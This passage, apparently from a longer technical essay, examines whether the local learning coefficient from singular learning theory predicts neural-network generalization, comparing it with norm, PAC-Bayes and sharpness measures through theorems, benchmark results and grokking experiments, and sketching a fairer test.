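They suggest that rescaling affects such a bound less than it affects sharpness alone, because rescalings that lower the curvature often raise the norm. The two-weight network with target slope 1 is a counterexample. At any minimum of the loss, its Hessian trace and its squared norm both equal w₁² + w₂², so both rise from 2 at (1, 1) to 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

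Allowing a different variance in each direction helps, but a Gaussian still cannot follow a curved valley. At (1, 1) in this network, a step of length t along the flat direction raises the loss by t⁴/8. To keep the average rise near 1/n, the Gaussian's width must shrink like n^(−1/4) along the valley and n^(−1/2) across it. The divergence then grows like ¾ log n. With the uniform distribution on the low-loss set, it grows like ½ log n, which matches the LLC.

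Norm-based bounds use the sizes of the weights and don't involve volume or curvature. Many of them multiply together the spectral norms of the layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves this product unchanged, but rescaling a single unit in this way can change it. Take two ReLU hidden units, each with its own input and both feeding one output, with all weights equal to 1. The product is 1.41. Multiplying one unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product to 10.05, although the network still computes the same function.

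### A local bound containing the LLC

Muta and Imaizumi prove a bound that contains the LLC and applies to individual weight settings. Let w₀ be a global minimum of the population loss. Within some distance δ of w₀, all settings satisfy

test loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λ(w₀)LB/n) + Cδ² + η

with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)). "Test loss" here means the population loss. L is a constant that limits how fast the loss on any example changes along the curved directions, and B is the largest loss on any example within the ball. C limits the changes along the flat directions. The margin η can be any positive number, and a larger η makes the guarantee more likely to hold. With B = 1 and 60,000 examples, η = 0.01 gives a probability of about 95%.

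The proof depends on how many different loss functions the ball contains, as measured by a covering number. The covering number at precision τ is the smallest number of representatives needed so that each network in the ball has a representative whose loss is within τ of its own on every example. A smaller covering number leaves fewer chances for a network to fit the training sample by luck.

At w₀, moving along a flat direction does not change the loss on any example to first order. Within the ball, such moves change it by at most about Cδ², so at any precision coarser than that, only the r curved directions need covering, where r is the Hessian rank. This gives a covering number of at most

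(1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²))^r.

Since r ≤ 2λ(w₀), Muta and Imaizumi then replace r with 2λ(w₀). A standard integral over τ turns the covering number into the square-root term.

Without this replacement, the bound would have r in place of 2λ, which is never worse and sometimes better. At the crossing in the reduced-rank example, r is 12 and 2λ is 14. The bound is therefore not evidence that the LLC has an advantage over Hessian rank.

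The bound is also numerically large. With λ = 7, L = B = 1 and 60,000 examples, the square-root term is 1.47. No loss in the ball exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative until n passes about 129,000. With an LLC of 1,000, roughly what Lau and colleagues estimated for their MNIST networks, that threshold rises to more than 18 million examples.

The theorem assumes that the loss is analytic, which excludes ReLU networks, and that the network at w₀ does as well as any possible function. It also assumes that training has ended near w₀. Because w₀ is a minimum, every parameter setting within δ of it has an excess loss of at most a constant times δ². Ending in this ball therefore guarantees a nearly optimal population loss, whatever the LLC. The theorem adds a comparison with the training loss, which one can measure.

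The Cδ² term does not shrink as n grows. Choosing a smaller ball reduces it but makes the assumption about training harder to satisfy. The bound also requires fixing w₀ before seeing the data, although different runs may end near different minima. Covering a k-dimensional surface of minima requires on the order of δ^(−k) balls. The simplest argument for making the bound hold in all of them at once would add a term of order B√(k log(1/δ)/n), so the bound would again depend on the number of free directions, k. A better proof might avoid this, since the minima on such a surface usually compute the same function.

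Muta and Imaizumi present the dependence on w₀ as an advantage over bounds that are the same for every solution. In their reduced-rank example, all three settings compute the same function, so they have identical training and test losses on every dataset. Yet if L and B are equal, the square-root term is 22% larger at the setting with an LLC of 10.5 than at the two settings with an LLC of 7. This difference can reflect only the worst networks near each setting.

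They also describe the bound as invariant under smooth reparametrization, unlike norm-based bounds. λ is invariant, but L, C and δ depend on the coordinates and are also affected by rescaling. In the two-weight network, for example, the gradient that L has to bound is about seven times larger at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

### What a theorem about SGD would need

PAC-Bayes bounds normally hold on average over random weights. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) develops versions that hold for a single network drawn from ρ. If ρ is uniform on the low-loss set, the ratio of its density to the prior's is constant on that set, so the complexity term is still about λ log n.

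To apply such a result to SGD, one would have to show that SGD's final weights are distributed somewhat like ρ. Suppose that SGD is at most M times as likely to end in any region as a draw from ρ is to land there. A guarantee for one draw from ρ then also holds for SGD, with at most M times the probability of failure. Keeping the original failure probability adds about log M to the complexity term. If log M is small compared with λ log n, that term still depends mainly on the LLC. In a network with millions of weights, however, even slight differences between the two distributions in each direction could make log M far larger than λ log n. Neither Wang and Yang nor Muta and Imaizumi estimate M for SGD.

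A proof would also have to use some feature of training that distinguishes y = w³x from y = cx, such as stopping before the training loss reaches its minimum. Otherwise it would predict different errors for two models that fit the same line. To show that the LLC adds information beyond the Hessian rank, the proof would need to keep the part of the loss that grows more slowly than quadratically, which Muta and Imaizumi's covering argument leaves out.

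## Tests against norm, PAC-Bayes and sharpness measures

No theorem shows that the LLC predicts generalization under ordinary training, so the case for using it this way rests on experiments. Other measures have gone through much harder tests than the LLC has. Norm-based measures often did badly on these tests. Some sharpness measures did fairly well, but none was reliable in every setting.

### How to test a predictor

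The basic test is to train many networks with different settings, such as the learning rate and the width, and check whether networks with higher values of the measure also have larger generalization gaps. The measure may use the training data but not the test data. Kendall's τ is then used to score how well the ranking of networks by the measure agrees with their ranking by generalization gap.

A high τ can be misleading. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a measure that detects only how many layers a network has. Depth strongly affected the generalization gap in the paper's experiments, so this measure would have a τ of 0.36 even if it ranked networks of equal depth at random.

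They therefore also calculate τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then average it over the groups for each setting and over the settings. This lowers the depth detector's score to 0.11. They stop training each network at about the same training loss, because otherwise the training loss alone could predict the gap.

### The large comparisons of 2019 to 2023

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. This gave 2,187 possible combinations. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures.

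The table gives τ for some of these measures on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference in error rate between new data and training data.

| Measure | All networks | Average over single settings | Only learning rate varies | Only dropout varies | Only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.67 | −0.76 | −0.91 |
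| Norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.71 | −0.08 | 0.55 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.72 | −0.36 | 0.82 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| True gap with added noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The path norm multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. The PAC-Bayes measure divides the norm of the weights by the largest amount of random noise that keeps the training error at or below 10%. Worst-case sharpness replaces the random noise with the most harmful change to the weights. The last row shows how well a nearly perfect predictor would do, one equal to the true gap plus random errors of about two percentage points.

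The spectral-norm bound ordered more pairs incorrectly than correctly, whichever setting varied. Scaled sharpness did best among these measures, ordering about 76% of pairs correctly when one setting changed at a time. Its average was slightly higher than the noisy gap's. Leaving the norm out of the PAC-Bayes and sharpness measures made little difference, so most of their success came from sensitivity to changes in the weights.

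Jiang and colleagues also looked for shared causes. A high learning rate, for example, might lower both sharpness and the gap without one affecting the other. They tested how much a measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap once up to two training settings are known. In the least favourable case, scaled sharpness removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty, compared with 16% for the noisy gap.

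Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to averaging because a good average can hide complete failure in some settings. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and scored each measure by its worst result. On this score, none did better than a coin flip, and every measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change in the settings.

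Most measures could predict the effect of changing the size of the training set. None reliably predicted the effects of changing width and depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures predicted them correctly for a large share of the changes. Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how a measure can work in one set of experiments and fail in another. The classifier's decision depends only on the sign of w·x, so doubling w changes no prediction. A support vector machine, however, chooses the shortest w that separates the classes by a fixed margin. After this training, a short w indicates that the classes are far apart, and its length helps to bound the error. Changing the length afterwards destroys this relation. A measure can thus predict generalization because of how training works, without causing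 it.

In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested sharpness on larger models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization* and found that sharpness scaled to the weights did not correlate well with generalization. It mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or harm generalization depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data.

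### The LLC in ResNet18

Lau and colleagues ran a simpler test of the LLC. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time and repeating each run with five random seeds. They tried five learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, seven batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and ten momentum values from 0 to 0.9. Momentum makes each update continue partly in the direction of earlier ones.

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave higher test accuracy and lower estimated LLCs. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not be used to distinguish between them. Lau and colleagues repeated the learning rate and batch size experiments with a momentum of 0.9 and got similar results.

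They also trained networks with weight decay (an L2 penalty). A stronger penalty led to a lower estimated LLC, even though they left the penalty out of the loss when estimating the LLC. They make no claim about test accuracy for these runs.

In Jiang and colleagues' terms, this is evidence from varying one setting at a time in one architecture on one dataset. Lau and colleagues present it as curves over training and do not calculate τ. They varied each setting around only one or two baselines, so the pattern might not hold for other combinations of settings. They did not vary dropout, width or depth, settings that caused problems for several of the earlier measures.

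The runs within each experiment also lasted the same number of steps, regardless of the loss they reached. After 30,000 steps, a network trained with a learning rate of 0.005 may be at an earlier stage of training than one trained with a learning rate of 0.2.

A shared cause could also explain the results. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, assuming that higher learning rates generalize better gave a τ of 0.73 when only the learning rate varied, so a measure that only reflected the learning rate would do just as well. The LLC moved in the right direction for three settings, which is better evidence than success with one. However, learning rate, batch size and momentum all affect how noisy SGD is, so the three experiments may be largely testing the same thing.

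Lau and colleagues did not compare the LLC with any rival measure on these networks. Sharpness might have ordered the networks equally well, because noisier training tends to end in flatter regions. As in the entropy-SGD experiment, the sampling runs were also so short that flatter minima could get lower estimates even if their exact LLCs were the same. With exact gradients and the usual temperature, a quadratic direction with curvature 1 would make about 93% of its full contribution by the end of a 3,000-step run, while one with curvature 0.1 would make only 23%.

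### From memorizing to generalizing

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and does poorly on others, and only much later begins to generalize. Training accuracy is perfect both before and after generalization begins, so it cannot be used to detect the change.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* follows the estimated LLC through this change in networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 53. The networks have 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs, and they train on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. Across 100 random seeds, the average LLC estimate, computed using only training data, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply. Experiments with other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays gave similar curves.

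The Hessian's trace, like the LLC, peaked before the networks generalized and then fell. The two diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the trace began to rise and the LLC kept falling towards a plateau. In this experiment, the LLC was no better than an ordinary sharpness measure at signalling generalization.

The sampler settings may explain part of the similarity. With nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 5, a quadratic direction with curvature 0.17 contributes only half of its full amount to the estimate, even with perfect sampling. The estimate, like the trace, therefore falls when gently curved directions become flatter.

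The paper's formulas do not clearly support its interpretation of the fall as a move from a memorizing region with a high LLC to a generalizing region with a low one. For these networks, the LLC of the memorizing solution is at most 27,136, while the formula for a typical generalizing solution gives 80,896, about three times as much. The generalizing solution has the lower LLC only if it effectively uses at most 343 of the 1,024 units. The paper allows for this but does not measure how many units the solution effectively uses.

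The formulas also differ in that the memorizing one holds the hidden layer fixed and varies only the output weights, whereas the generalizing one includes all the weights. Letting the hidden layer vary could raise the LLC of the memorizing solution.

Width is a clearer problem for the LLC as a predictor of generalization. The final estimate rose in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width learned to generalize. Ranking the networks by LLC would wrongly predict that the wider ones generalize worse. The fall in the LLC during training is therefore informative about one network over time, but does not give a way to compare networks of different sizes.

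With higher learning rates, the gap between training and validation accuracy was smaller on average over training, and the LLC peaked lower. As with ResNet18, the learning rate could have caused both.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on the same addition task, and 168 of them grokked. He tested whether the change in free energy between the memorizing and generalizing stages predicts how long grokking takes. The relation had the expected direction but was weak. A second test, on 60 very small networks, was inconclusive because the direction of the relation depended on how he detected the transitions.

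He estimated the LLC before and after grokking only in the networks that grokked. Without estimates from the other 332, one cannot tell whether the LLC also falls in networks that never generalize.

Lakkapragada also mentions, in a footnote and without numbers, a case in which the LLC ranked two models in the wrong order. He fitted a sine-like function with a wide ReLU network, which memorized the data, and with a linear model built from sines and cosines, which generalized. The memorizing network had the lower estimated LLC. The two models have different architectures, and his LLC estimates for polynomial regression were also too low, so sampling errors may have contributed. Still, the result fits the theory, since a network with many redundant weights can have a low LLC whatever function it has learned.

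*Less is More* (2025) compares runs that grokked with runs that did not, using a different signal. It measures the local dimension of a model's internal representations, meaning the number of directions in which nearby representations spread out. On modular addition, this dimension, measured on training data alone, rose and then dropped significantly in the runs that grokked. In two runs with too little training data to grok in the time allowed, it rose and then stayed mostly flat.

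### Sharpness and complexity together

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent test of rival measures in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* They suspected that earlier studies had lost information by combining sharpness and a norm into one number, so they kept the two separate and predicted a smaller generalization gap only when a network was lower on both.

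They used twelve combinations of dataset, architecture and optimizer. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the architectures included ResNet18, the convolutional network VGG13 and vision transformers. For each combination they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They trained 590 networks and kept the 455 whose training loss was at most 0.01.

Their sharpness measures scale the change in each weight to that weight's size. Two use the Hessian, so they describe only very small changes. The other two measure the rise in loss when weights change by a substantial fraction of their size, typically around half for the noise-based version. They paired each of these with four measures of complexity: the norm of the weights, the path norm, the product of spectral norms, and a "function norm", the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

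The table shows how often some of these measures rank a pair of networks in the wrong order. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The last row covers only pairs in which one network is lower on both measures.

| Measure | ResNet18 | ResNet18 without batch normalization | Vision transformer | WideResNet without batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 55.4% | 63.4% | 84.8% | 58.1% |
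| Rise in loss from large random changes | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.6% | 46.3% |
| Norm of the weights | 14.0% | 36.4% | 13.0% | 41.9% |
| Function norm | 25.7% | 16.2% | 12.0% | 29.1% |
| Rise in loss and function norm together | 1.5% | 1.5% | 9.4% | 31.3% |

In eleven of the twelve settings, the combination in the last row was wrong on at most 12.8% of the pairs it covered. No combination of measures worked well in the remaining setting, which used WideResNet (a wider version of ResNet) without batch normalization, a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network. When Cheng and colleagues pooled networks from different architectures, optimizers and datasets, the combination in the last row had an error rate between 2.1% and 6.6%. Replacing the function norm with the norm of the weights raised the error rate to between 9.2% and 30.7%.

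These rates look better than those for single measures partly because the combination makes no prediction for the hard cases, where the two measures disagree. For ResNet18, the individual error rates imply that the measures disagree on about 37% of pairs. If their errors were independent, both measures would be wrong on about 5% of the pairs on which they agree. The actual figure is 1.5%, so the measures do complement each other.

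The function norm may also have an advantage because this study measures the gap as a difference in loss, whereas Jiang and colleagues used error rates. A network with larger outputs is usually more confident, so each mistake on new data adds more to its loss. The function norm could therefore predict the gap in loss without predicting how many mistakes a network makes. The settings also varied together within each group of networks, so these error rates do not rule out a shared cause.

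The effect of scale is the result most relevant to the LLC. Using larger changes to the weights improved the sharpness measure far more than choosing between the Hessian's trace and its largest eigenvalue. In ResNet18 without batch normalization, combining the weight norm with the Hessian trace gave an error rate of 49.5%. Replacing the trace with the rise in loss under large weight changes reduced the error rate to 3.4%.

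LLC estimates also depend on finite changes to the weights. If they predict generalization, they may do so for the same reason as large-scale sharpness, and the volume-scaling exponent that defines the LLC may contribute little.

Other measures have also done well in smaller comparisons, including the soft rank of Shoham and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues report that Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the gap than the other sharpness measures they tried, on ResNet18 and several other tasks. However, they tried different values of the order q and plotted the one with the highest correlation, which makes the result look better than if they had fixed q in advance.

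### A test that would include the LLC

Cheng and colleagues did not test the LLC, and no published study seems to have compared it with these measures on a large set of trained networks. Such a study would be computationally feasible, because in the ResNet18 experiments on learning rate, estimating one LLC used about 40% as many training examples as training the network did.

A fair comparison would vary width, depth, dropout and the other settings in combination, and stop every network at the same training loss. It would measure the LLC, sharpness at several scales, the soft rank and the main norms on the same networks. Researchers would need to fix the sampler settings before looking at any test results, and count failed or negative LLC estimates against the LLC, since discarding them could remove the networks on which it performs worst. Scores for each setting, including the worst, would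 show whether a good average hides failures.

The most informative pairs would be networks that differ only in random seed, because no setting could explain a difference in both the LLC and the gap. These differences may be small. With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 10%, each measured error rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the study would need many seeds or a larger test set.

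The study would also have to separate the exponent from curvature. It could compare networks whose loss rises equally under large random changes, and check whether those with lower LLC estimates still tend to have smaller gaps. It could also subtract from each estimate half of MacKay's count, calculated at the sampler's scale, which equals the estimate when the loss is quadratic. If the remainder predicted the gap among networks with the same settings, the LLC estimate would contain useful information that the Hessian does not. If only the full estimate predicted it, curvature would be enough to explain the result.
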